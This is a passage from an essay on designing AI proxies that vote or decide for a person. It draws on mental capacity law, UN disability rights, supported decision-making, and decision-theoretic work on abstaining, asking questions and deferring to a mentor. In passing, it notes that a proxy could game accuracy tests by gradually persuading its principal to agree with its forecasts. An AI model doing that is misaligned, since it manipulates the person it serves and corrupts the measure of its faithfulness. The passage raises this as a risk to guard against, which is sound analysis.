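The Supreme Court moved this test closer to substituted judgment in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). Mr James was 68 and had been in intensive care for about seven months when his doctors asked for a declaration that they could lawfully withhold resuscitation and other invasive treatment, according to 39 Essex Chambers' summary of the case (2013). The trial judge refused, but the Court of Appeal granted the declarations after hearing new evidence about his condition. The Supreme Court held that decision-makers must try to put themselves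 in the patient's place, ask what his attitude to the treatment is or would be, and consult the people looking after him about it. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, rejected the suggestion that the test was what a reasonable patient would think. A proxy would make a similar mistake if it filled gaps in its principal's record with a typical person's answer.

According to Jones (2014), in *Case Comment*, the court also concluded that a treatment can be worthwhile without affecting the underlying disease, and that recovery doesn't have to mean a return to full health. The court preferred the trial judge's approach but upheld the Court of Appeal's result. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary (2013), Mr James had deteriorated so much by the time of the appeal that the treatments were no longer in his best interests. His likely attitude was therefore important to the decision but did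 not settle it.

The Act also covers instructions applied in a situation their author did not foresee. An adult can make an advance decision to refuse a specified treatment, to take effect if she later loses capacity. Under section 25, the refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which she did not anticipate and which would have affected her decision. An unforeseen move to a different hospital might not have affected it, but a new drug that removed the side effects she feared could well have.

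Ana's old instruction to support anything that lowers fees would probably not cover the sensor proposal, the same result as under inverse reward design. In English law, a refusal that doesn't apply can still count as a written statement of the person's wishes under section 4. Ana's proxy could likewise treat her instruction as evidence that she cares about fees, rather than as an order.

Spain went further towards substituted judgment when it reformed its Civil Code in 2021. The preamble to BOE's *Ley 8/2021* (2021) describes a move away from a system in which other people mostly made decisions in place of disabled adults. The main measure a court can now order is the appointment of an assistant, the *curador*, who can represent the person only in exceptional cases. Courts must review such measures at least every three years, or six in exceptional cases. A relative who already looks after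 someone informally can get a court's permission to represent them in a single act without wider proceedings.

Article 249 of Spain's reformed code covers cases where considerable effort has failed to establish what a person wants. Her representative must then take account of her life history, her beliefs and values, and the factors she would have considered, to reach the decision she would have made herself. The English Act lists much the same evidence, but requires the decision-maker to use it to decide what is best for her. The Spanish representative can draw on more than her past choices, but still has to say what she would have chosen when she may never have had a view.

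### Support first, then the best interpretation

Spain's reform was a response to article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The article gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to provide the support disabled people need to use it. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a contract. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) distinguishes it from mental capacity, which is skill in making decisions and varies between people and with the circumstances. According to the committee, poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity.

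In hard cases, paragraph 21 of the comment requires others to first make "significant efforts" to establish the person's will and preferences. If that is impracticable, they must adopt the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of deciding what is in the person's best interests. The comment doesn't explain how to tell which interpretation is best. It is also guidance that courts may find persuasive, but it does not bind them as the treaty binds states.

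In *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, Skowron (2019) argues against the natural reading of "best interpretation" as the most accurate one, because interpreting people changes what they want. In one of Skowron's examples, a man isn't sure what he wants to eat until his friend remarks that they haven't had fish for a long time. The man then realises that fish would be perfect. He formed this preference in response to the remark, so it would be a mistake to say that his friend had uncovered a hidden desire for fish.

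We can't tell good influences of this kind from bad ones just by checking whether the interpreter is accurate. Suppose a controlling carer asks "are you really sure?" whenever a woman tries to do something independently, but never when she relies on the carer. She may eventually stop wanting independence, and the carer's report that she doesn't want it would then be accurate. An interpreter can also describe a person's current preferences perfectly without ever mentioning options she hasn't heard of. Skowron would therefore judge the process of interpretation by all the rights in the Convention, with accuracy as only one requirement. For example, an interpreter might start by presuming that a person wants the chance to do paid work, as long as she has an opportunity to disagree.

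The argument shows a weakness in tests of a proxy's accuracy, since a voting agent would score better every month if it gradually persuaded its principal to agree with its forecasts.

Skowron also discusses Gary, a man with a severe learning disability who enjoys his life but is terrified of hospitals. He probably has pneumonia, which only a hospital can treat. Even with help, he may be unable to choose between his wish to live and his wish to stay away. Skowron argues that if someone else has to choose, that person must admit to making the choice and not attribute it to Gary's "authentic" self. Ana's proxy faces a similar conflict with much less at stake. If it votes without consulting her, it should state in its rationale that her votes conflicted and that the software made the choice, because it would be false to say that Ana believes privacy matters more than fees.

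*Realising 'will, preferences and rights'*, a 2019 article that draws on fieldwork with people who support others' decisions, objects that Skowron reads too much into the comment. It argues that the committee meant best interpretation as a fallback for rare cases, such as a stranger in a coma. People usually take each other's stated wishes at face value, and someone who goes out to buy an ice cream doesn't need anyone to interpret that choice. This is probably the better reading of paragraph 21, but Skowron's point about influence doesn't depend on how the paragraph is read. The point is strongest for questions the person has never considered, because their preference is then most likely to form in conversation with whoever asks.

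Lawyers also disagree about whether best interpretation would produce different decisions from best interests. Some scholars Skowron cites believe that states could amend best-interests systems to comply with the Convention. Skowron considers any comparison premature until the meaning of the new standard is clearer, and adds that best-interests systems are more complicated in practice than their statutes suggest. After *Aintree*, an English judge and a supporter following the UN comment would gather much the same evidence about a person's attitudes, and in many cases would probably reach the same result. They should differ when they know what she would want but think it bad for her, since only the judge may overrule her for that reason. When they cannot work out what she would want, both have to base the decision on something other than her preferences.

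### Whether anyone should have the power to substitute a decision

The committee wants states to abolish substitute decision-making, including guardianship, rather than keep it and offer support alongside it. The comment describes these as systems that take away a person's legal capacity, even for one decision, let others appoint a decision-maker against her will, and base decisions on her supposed objective best interests. Skowron notes that, under a 2018 correction, basing decisions on supposed best interests is enough for a system to count as substitute decision-making.

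One argument for abolition is that tests of mental capacity discriminate. In the committee's view, authorities apply them to disabled people and remove a basic right based on doubtful judgments about how their minds work. Other people don't have to pass such a test before making a foolish investment. Series and Nilsson (2018), in *Article 12 CRPD*, explain that many disability campaigners see guardianship as closely tied to forced treatment, confinement in institutions, and the loss of the rights to vote, marry and own property. Reforms that added hearings and appeals did not satisfy these critics. One of them, the lawyer Gerard Quinn, called the result "an ever more perfect and safeguarded process of loss".

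The main argument for keeping some substitute decisions concerns people whose present wishes are missing or seem temporary. *Realising 'will, preferences and rights'* quotes clinicians who describe patients giving away everything they own during a delusion, or acting during a manic episode in ways that later make them deeply ashamed. After recovering, some ask why nobody stopped them. The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposes that when a person's will, meaning her deeply held and fairly stable values, conflicts with her preferences of the moment, her will should prevail. Critics reply that this brings back capacity assessment under another name. It also puts great trust in whoever decides which of her wishes belong to her will.

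Incapacity is so common that every legal system has to provide for it. Funer and Hempeler cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked capacity when key decisions had to be made. Disabled people disagree about whether to abolish substitute decisions. Series and Nilsson report that some users and survivors of psychiatric services object more to the nature and consequences of particular interventions than to intervention as such, and that people with dementia, perhaps the largest group affected in industrialised countries, seem to have had little part in negotiating article 12. Its wording was deliberately ambiguous so that states with guardianship laws could sign. When Series and Nilsson wrote, no state had entirely abolished substitute decisions.

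Iris, another of Skowron's examples, has recurrent depression. During an episode she stops taking her medication, says she wants to die, and refuses help from a crisis team. People generally mean what they say, but Iris has often sought treatment during such episodes, so there is real doubt about what she wants. Skowron would have the team try to persuade her. If the threat to her life were imminent, the team could use coercion, but only under a law that applied equally to people without disabilities, and only if the team could realistically expect to resolve the doubt or win her cooperation afterwards. Such coercion would effectively be a substitute decision, though a much more limited one than guardianship.

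The abolitionists have the stronger case against broad and lasting guardianship. Their case is weaker when a decision can't wait and the person can't make it with any amount of support, because someone else then has to choose the best interpretation of the person's wishes.

### Supported decision-making agreements

In a supported decision-making agreement, a person chooses someone to help her decide but keeps the decision for herself. In 2015, Texas became the first American state to recognise such agreements by statute. Under its law, an adult with a disability can authorise a supporter to help her gather information, understand her options and their consequences, and communicate her decision. Both sign the agreement before two witnesses or a notary, and either can end it. For example, a woman choosing a flat might have her brother explain the lease and come with her to the landlord's office,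 but she would sign the lease herself.

The supporter may not make the decision. In Texas, the supporter may help obtain only information relevant to the decisions the agreement covers. The UN committee also requires that support follow what the person wants, not what others think is good for her, and that she be free to refuse or end it at any time. Outsiders such as banks must be able to check who the supporter is and to challenge a supporter who seems to be ignoring her wishes. The committee also forbids undue influence, which it identifies by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation in the relationship. Protection against such influence must still leave her free to take risks and make mistakes.

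Published evaluations have mostly been small pilots that relied heavily on participants' own accounts. They help show how the arrangements work, but are weak evidence of whether people make better decisions or suffer less abuse. The fieldwork behind *Realising ‘will, preferences and rights’* found that supporters could widen a person's choices by introducing her to new experiences, or steer her towards the options they favoured. Supporting someone was also emotionally demanding. According to the article, passing a law or funding a programme will not be enough, partly because good support depends on people who know the person well. People with intellectual disabilities often have few such people outside their close family, and the networks of people with dementia tend to shrink.

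Software could provide some of this help cheaply and at any hour. Ana's proxy could translate the insurer's contract into plain language and list what would leave her flat, instead of voting for her. It could still steer her, since it would choose which clauses to explain first. The committee also wants support to build a person's skills and confidence so that she can manage with less help if she wishes, whereas a company that charges for each decision earns more if she keeps relying on it.

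### Decisions that nobody may make for another person

Sections 27 to 29 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* list decisions that nobody may make for another person under the Act. Section 27 covers consent to marriage, a civil partnership, sexual relations, a divorce based on two years' separation, an adoption, and fertility treatment that requires consent under the embryology laws. It also covers carrying out a person's parental responsibilities, except those that concern a child's property. Section 28 covers psychiatric treatment that the Mental Health Act already regulates, and section 29 covers voting in referendums and elections for public office.

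The Act gives no reasons for the list, but most of the items have a plausible rationale. Consent to marriage matters because the person getting married gives it. A daughter might be certain that her father would have married his partner, but even if she is right, she can't consent for him. Funer and Hempeler make a related point about advance directives, again following Buchanan and Brock. A directive and a prediction are both evidence of what a patient would choose, but only the directive is also "performative", meaning that by making it she exercises her authority over her own treatment.

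There is a further reason to bar a son from choosing his mother's vote. He would in effect have two votes, and no one could check his choice against hers without giving up the secrecy of the ballot. The ban doesn't take away her own right to vote. The UN committee maintains that poor decision-making ability can never justify excluding someone from an election, and that she is entitled to vote in secret with help from a person of her choice.

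Under these exclusions, someone who can't consent to marriage, however much help they get, can't marry. Parliament accepted that result for a short list of acts, but it lets attorneys make some other serious decisions within limits. An attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment for the person who appointed them only if the appointing document expressly allows it. An attorney who manages the person's property can make gifts only on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, or to charities the person supported or might have supported, and the gifts must be of reasonable size.

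Ana's cooperative is not a public body, so section 29 does not cover a vote on sensors. The reasons behind it still apply to some extent, since other members may expect each vote to reflect a neighbour's opinion. They apply more strongly to consent for the insurer to collect data from her home. A proxy's designer could sensibly follow the English structure by giving the software general authority over routine votes, requiring Ana's express permission for any agreement about her home or data, and barring it from a few acts regardless of her instructions.

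### What carries over to an AI proxy

Software can't hold a lasting power of attorney under the English Act. Section 10 requires the attorney to be an adult, though a trust corporation can also hold a power that covers only property. Funer and Hempeler mention a proposal to let an "autonomy algorithm" decide, ahead of their relatives, for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate. English law would not let anyone appoint such an algorithm as an attorney, however accurate it was. As with the general law of agency, the rules can guide the design of a proxy but give it no legal status.

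The biggest difference is that most principals, like Ana, can decide for themselves and are easy to reach. An English attorney for health and welfare has no authority while the person can decide for herself. Section 4 requires the decision-maker to consider when she might regain capacity, and the UN comment requires significant efforts to learn her wishes before anyone interprets them. If the law expects this much for a patient who can barely communicate, a proxy has little excuse for guessing the answer to an important, unfamiliar question when a message would reach its principal that evening.

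However, Ana can tell her proxy to handle routine votes without consulting her, and respecting her autonomy includes following that instruction. A patient who has lost capacity can no longer give or withdraw such permission, which is one reason the law places so many duties on whoever decides for her. The proxy's duty to ask Ana should therefore give way to her instructions, but only for decisions she understood she was delegating.

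The usual ranking of evidence in healthcare carries over well to a value proxy. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, the patient's expressed wishes come first, her presumed wishes second, and her best interests last. They place AI predictions in the second category and argue that developers should put more effort into helping people state their wishes in advance. They admit that such efforts have had mixed results, with low uptake and often little reflection. A proxy has an advantage over a hospital form because it can raise a question when a real decision makes it concrete. Ana, for example, may find it easier to think about sensors when she has a contract to read.

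Other parts of the law need more care when applied to a proxy. Section 4 requires decision-makers to consult family and carers where appropriate, but a proxy that questioned Ana's friends about her views on privacy would invade her privacy. The UN committee is already concerned about how much personal information substitute decision-makers obtain, and a proxy may hold years of messages. Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest. A son who stands to inherit has an obvious conflict, but a proxy's provider may have commercial ties to the insurer without Ana knowing.

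The best-interests standard is the least suitable one to borrow. A court uses it because someone must decide and the person can't, and the court hears evidence and argument and its decision can be appealed. Ana's proxy would make the same kind of judgment alone and in seconds. If Ana doesn't answer before the vote closes, the law of incapacity gives no good reason to treat her as unable to decide.

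## Abstaining and what it costs

If the vote on the sensors closes before Ana answers, her proxy can abstain. Whether that is better than voting on its best guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right and what happens if the proxy doesn't vote.

### How sure the proxy should be before acting

Suppose a right choice gains Ana *G*, a wrong one loses her *L*, and abstaining is worth 0. If the proxy's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, acting on it is worth, on average,

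*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* = *p*(*G* + *L*) − *L*

The proxy should therefore act only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The threshold is 50% if *G* and *L* are equal, about 67% if *L* is twice *G*, and 90% if *L* is nine times *G*. A proxy that is 70% sure should therefore act if a mistake loses twice what a right choice gains, but not if it loses nine times as much.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) turns the same rule into a scoring rule for tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's confidence is above *t*. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 3 points and notes that the original preprint gave it as 2. A penalty of 2 would lower the threshold to 67%.

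Language models don't reliably follow such rules. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when the penalty for a mistake far outweighed the reward. As the penalty rose, their stated confidence stayed about the same, so the fault lay in how they used it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that one model, Gemma 27B, used a confidence threshold of about 39% when it had no instructions on when to abstain. That is too low for any task where the penalty for a mistake is at least as large as the reward for a right answer. These findings are another reason to have a separate program apply the threshold. The program still needs a good estimate of *p*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't provide an estimate of how likely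 it is to be right.

Acting when the proxy should abstain, or abstaining when it should act, does little harm if *p* is close to the threshold. The average loss is (*G* + *L*) times the distance between *p* and the threshold. If *G* is 1 and *L* is 2, acting at 60% confidence loses 0.2 on average, and acting at 50% loses 0.5. Rough values for *G* and *L* are therefore often good enough, unless the stakes are very high.

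### What happens by default

Abstaining is rarely worth exactly 0. If its value is *A*, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*L* + *A*) / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose Ana's boiler breaks in January and her proxy has to pick one of several replacements. The right boiler is worth 10 to her, an unsuitable one −10, and going without heating −8. With *A* at −8, the threshold falls from 50% to 10%, so the proxy should buy a boiler even if it is far from sure which one she would choose.

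The value of abstaining from a vote depends on what the other voters do and how the organisation counts votes. According to Robert's Rules' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the best-known American manual of meeting procedure, abstentions have no effect on the outcome when a proposal needs a majority or two thirds of the votes cast. When it needs a majority of the members present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

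Christopher Newport University's *How Abstentions Affect Faculty Senate Votes* gives the example of a motion with 7 votes for, 6 against and 2 abstentions. The motion passes if it needs a majority of votes cast, but fails if it needs a majority of the 15 members present. The note's author recalls that earlier senates had always counted members present, although the handbook had no such rule. A proxy that had read only the handbook would have misjudged the effect of abstaining.

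Abstentions decided a much larger vote in November 2025, when Tesla's shareholders considered whether the board should authorise an investment in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reports 1.06 billion votes for, 916.3 million against and more than 473 million abstentions. The advisory measure received about 54% of the votes cast for or against it, but it failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which lowered its share to about 43%.

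An abstention can have opposite effects within one institution. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* explains that most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, and that an abstention counts as a vote against. On subjects that require unanimity, such as admitting new members, the Council says an abstention does not prevent a decision.

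A proxy should therefore check the counting rule before it abstains. Suppose that, through its effect on the result, a vote that matches Ana's view gains her 1 and a vote against it loses her 1. Suppose also that a wrong vote loses her another 1 because it puts a view she rejects on record in her name. If the cooperative counts only votes cast, the gain from a right vote, *G*, is 1 and the loss from a wrong vote, *L*, is 2, so the proxy should vote only if it is more than two thirds sure of her view.

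If the cooperative counts members present, abstaining has the same effect as a no vote. When the proxy's best guess is that Ana would vote yes, abstaining is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*, and the threshold for voting yes falls to 60%. When its best guess is that she would vote no, it can abstain and get the same result without attributing a view to her.

These thresholds depend on the extra harm of misrepresenting her. If Ana cared only about the result, *G* and *L* would be equal under the votes-cast rule and the threshold would be one half. The better guess on a yes-or-no question is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the proxy would have almost no reason to abstain. The main exception would be a proposal that other members understood better and that she would want to leave to them.

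### When many proxies abstain together

Suppose Ana's cooperative has 100 members. Sixty vote directly, 35 for the sensors and 25 against, and the other 40 have proxies. If those 40 considered the question, 10 would vote yes and 30 no, so the whole membership would reject the proposal 55 to 45. The table shows the average result for different ways the proxies might behave, counting every member as present.

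| What the 40 proxies do | Yes | No | Majority of votes cast | Majority of members present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote as their principals would | 45 | 55 | Fails | Fails |
| Abstain | 35 | 25 | Passes | Fails |
| Guess with 60% accuracy | 53 | 47 | Passes | Passes |
| Guess with 80% accuracy | 49 | 51 | Fails | Fails |
| Follow a model default of yes | 75 | 25 | Passes | Passes |

If all 40 proxies abstain and the cooperative counts only votes cast, it installs sensors that most members would have opposed. Counting all members present would stop the sensors, but the same rule would block a popular proposal if most of the 40 members with proxies had been in favour. Guessing may be no better than abstaining, because the proxies need to be more than 75% accurate to reverse the result on votes cast, and a shared default can produce a large majority for something most members don't want.

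Proxies are likely to abstain together because many of them share a model, as Event Horizon's agents do, and a threshold for abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 1,000 tasks for robots. Adding an explicit abstention policy to the prompt raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for one of Google's robotics models, and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. These tasks were not votes, but a company that made a similar change to its voting agents could remove thousands of people from a decision at once. Someone who wanted to pass an unpopular proposal could also word it in unfamiliar terms so that proxies would abstain.

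Low participation makes it easier for a small group to decide a vote. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) describes this risk for a blockchain that leaves explicit abstentions out of the count. If only 10% of the currency takes part, a group holding 7% of the total could pass proposals that need 67% approval. Requiring a minimum turnout would prevent this, but if half of the currency had to take part and only 15% did, no proposal could pass.

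A cooperative could reduce the risk by asking proxies to report when they abstain for lack of evidence. If 40 of 100 proxies abstained for that reason, the cooperative could postpone the vote.

### Steps between acting and abstaining

A proxy can often do something less drastic than vote yes or stay silent. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, explains that critical actions are often irreversible, so an agent that notices the problem too late can't fix it with a verbal correction. If Ana can undo an action, the loss from a mistake is smaller, so the proxy needs less confidence to take it.

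For example, suppose Ana would gain 4 from a permanent sensor contract if she wanted it and lose 16 if she didn't. The proxy would need to be 80% sure that she wanted it before supporting it. If an amendment let residents cancel after three months and cut the possible loss to 4, the proxy would need to be only 50% sure. But the insurer would still have the data it received before the cancellation. The proxy therefore has to consider which effects of the decision are reversible. A trial that kept the data inside the building would be much safer than one that sent it to the insurer.

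The proxy could also act on only part of a proposal. If the meeting agreed to vote separately on the fee cut and the data licence, the proxy could support lower fees and abstain on the licence. If the principal has many shares, the proxy could split them for and against a proposal, but this mostly weakens the vote. Casting 60 shares for a proposal and 40 against has the same effect on the margin as casting 20 for it and withholding 80.

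Delay gives Ana time to answer, and is most useful when waiting does little harm. The proxy can ask the meeting to postpone the vote if the insurer's offer stays open for a month, but if the offer expires that evening, postponing has the same effect as rejecting it.

If the proxy abstains, it can publish its reason so that other members don't mistake Ana's silence for indifference or opposition. "This member's instructions do not cover data from her home" would be enough, and would reveal less about her than a summary of her old votes. Abstentions can also influence what happens next. Molla's *Tesla shareholders support Musk much more than Musk's xAI* quotes the company as saying that it would examine its next steps in light of the results, including the high number of abstentions.

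The EU has a formal version of this for foreign policy decisions that require unanimity. A member state that abstains with a declaration need not apply the decision itself but accepts that it commits the Union. The decision fails if the states that do this make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population. A cooperative could similarly let Ana's proxy abstain on the building's contract and exempt her flat from it until she decides.

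### Formal results on caution

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which a machine learning agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't safely find out which is which by trying them, so it needs another source of knowledge, such as a mentor.

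*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand control to a mentor. The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gathers evidence. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β, then picks the plan with the best worst case across those models. Suppose it assigns 70% probability to the sensors being harmless, 26% to the insurer raising premiums, and 4% to a leak that reveals when residents are away. If β is 95%, the agent ignores the leak because the other two models already total 96%. If β is 97%, it plans for the leak too.

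To decide whether to defer, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then estimates how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst case is zero, the lowest possible value, which means every plan looks disastrous in at least one plausible model.

The main safety result applies to events that have never happened before, even if the designers can't describe them. The probability that the agent never causes such an event for the first time is at least

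1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the probability the agent initially gave to the true model of the world, and *c* × *w* is the probability it initially gave to an identical model except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. No evidence can separate the two models until the event happens, so an agent with a high enough β keeps planning for the model in which reward stops. If *c* × *w* is 0.001, a β of 95% guarantees nothing because the formula gives a negative number, but a β of 99.99% guarantees a probability of at least 90%. The mentor can still cause the event, and the guarantee covers only events the agent's models can detect.

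Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and a set large enough to make that likely would require an impossible amount of computation. They say the agent is practical only with a very simple set of models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) still calls it an open question how to approximate a related method, in which an agent imitates its mentor pessimistically.

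The agent would also be an imperfect delegate. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor earns 1 for choosing heads and 0.5 for choosing tails, and decides by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. A proxy built this way could depart from Ana's choices whenever another choice scored higher on its measure of reward.

Later work relies on similarity between situations instead of a vast set of world models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and that the distance between the two limits any loss of safety. It also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class simple enough to learn. The agent usually follows the policy it has learned, but asks the mentor when the current situation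 is too far from any comparable one it has asked about.

Let *T* be the number of decisions and *n* the number of dimensions needed to describe each situation. Leaving out constants and factors specific to the problem, the limits are

extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor: *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)) × log *T*

number of questions: *T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2)) × log *T*

As *T* grows, the extra risk and the share of decisions that need a question both approach zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that without the assumption about a learnable class, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

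The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, and that can never start again. The reward the agent loses compared with its mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow roughly no faster than *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)). This limit is weak when situations are complicated. Ignoring the omitted factors, it would allow about 32,000 questions in a million decisions if *n* were 1, but about 534,000 if *n* were 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are.

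Ana's proxy would have trouble meeting these assumptions. She may vote only a few dozen times a year, and the proxy doesn't know how closely the sensors resemble hallway cameras. The theorems also assume the mentor has a fixed policy, but Ana may have no settled answer to a question she has never considered.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no mentor to ask. It can abstain, which always earns 0, or act, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that similar situations bring similar rewards and that acting is worthwhile in the most familiar situation. The agent acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of it where the evidence shows harm.

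When this agent abstains, it learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted. If every situation is far from any familiar one, no method can guarantee that the agent's average loss, compared with the best choices, will shrink to zero. Even when some situations are familiar, the agent misses good opportunities outside its trusted region, which Liaw and Plaut call "the price of caution".

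Their agent can always fall back on a safe option, but a voting proxy often can't. If the cooperative required a majority of members present, abstaining would have the same effect as voting no, so a proxy that abstained on every unfamiliar proposal would help defeat an urgent repair to the building's gas pipes.

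## Asking the principal and choosing among the three responses

A proxy that can't tell what its principal wants can often ask her instead of abstaining. But a question takes up her time, and she may not reply before the decision is due. Whether to ask depends on the value of information, which is how much the decision is expected to improve if the proxy learns the answer first. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate this in the 1960s.

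### What Ana's answer is worth

Ana's proxy starts from its current belief, which is that there is a 60% chance she favours the sensor proposal. Suppose a vote that matches her view is worth 10 to her, a vote that goes against it is worth −10, and abstaining is worth 0. If the proxy has to act now, its best choice is to vote for the proposal, which is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

The proxy then considers how she might answer. There is a 60% chance that she says yes, in which case it would vote for the proposal, and a 40% chance that she says no, in which case it would vote against. Either vote would match her view and be worth 10, compared with 2 without her answer, so her answer would improve the decision by 8. If interrupting her subtracts 1, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 overall.

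This assumes that she is certain to reply. Suppose there is only a 25% chance that she replies in time, and the proxy votes for the proposal if she doesn't. Asking is then worth

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 3

This is still better than voting without asking. The proxy should generally ask when the chance of a reply, multiplied by the improvement it would bring, is greater than the burden of the interruption. Here 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the proxy should ask if the burden is 1. If Ana is at a wedding and the burden is 3, the total value of asking is only 1, and the proxy should vote without disturbing her.

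Now suppose a wrong vote costs her 20. Voting for the proposal is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a proxy that can't ask should abstain. If it can ask, at a cost of 1, it should also abstain when she doesn't reply:

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0 − 1 = 1.5

If the proxy asked and then voted for the proposal whenever its principal stayed silent, asking would be worth 0. A proxy therefore needs to decide before asking whether it will vote or abstain if it gets no answer.

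| Situation | Vote for | Abstain | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reply, asking costs 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 25% chance of a reply, asking costs 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 25% chance of a reply, asking costs 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% chance of a reply, asking costs 1, wrong vote costs 20 | −2 | 0 | 1.5 |

This calculation depends on the proxy being only 60% sure. If it were 95% sure because it had mistaken the model default for Ana's view, it would value an answer it was certain to get at only 1, and a 25% chance of an answer at 0.25, so it would vote without asking. The proxy therefore has to check whether it is guessing before it calculates what an answer is worth.

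### Putting the calculation into software

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language-model agents a version of this calculation. The model lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility, and drafts a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, it simulates the possible answers, re-estimates the probabilities after each one, and finds the best action. In symbols,

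VoI(question) = Σ P(answer) × V(belief after that answer) − V(current belief)

where V is the expected utility of the best action under a given belief. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, updates its belief with the real answer, and repeats the process. It acts once no question is worth its cost, or when it reaches a limit on the number of questions.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks. The agent guessed which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnosed which of 15 medical conditions a patient had, recommended a flight after seeing five of a traveller's past choices, and shopped online from requests the researchers had made vague, such as "buy a t-shirt" with no size or colour. They compared the method with asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed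 a threshold. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions.

The new method's largest advantages came from taking the stakes into account. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying the animal in a guessing game. In one medical case, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold asked nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the new method asked thirteen and got it right. In one animal game, the new method answered correctly after eight questions, at only 55% confidence, while the threshold agent asked seventeen.

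With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the new method scored 14.14 on the two guessing games combined, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. An agent that always asked 20 questions about the animal and ten about the patient scored 14.40. It did well because the penalty was so small. With a penalty of 0.05, its score fell to 6.00, while the new method scored 9.07.

The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was very high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. This is a weakness for personal proxies, because a busy principal has little time for questions. The tests also gave the agent the value of each outcome and the penalty for each question, both of which Ana's proxy would have to estimate.

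### Acting first and accepting corrections

If a principal can change the result afterwards, her proxy can also learn what she wants by acting on its best guess and waiting for her to object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by adding the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting.

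Ana's case shows why this can be attractive. Suppose that she can change her vote until the ballot closes. The proxy votes for the proposal and sends her a notice, which there is a 25% chance she reads in time. Ignoring the cost of her attention, this is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10) = 4

Asking first is also worth 4 before subtracting her effort. Suppose glancing at the notice takes her no effort and writing back takes effort worth 1. Asking first is then worth 3, because she always has to write back. Voting first is worth 3.9 on average, because she writes back only when the guess is wrong and she sees that it is, which happens 10% of the time. Voting first loses this advantage if the vote is final, or if seeing a vote already cast in her name makes her less likely to question it.

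Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 ambiguous factual questions and on simulated cooking tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. In the cooking tasks, their method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences. A model that other researchers trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than their method.

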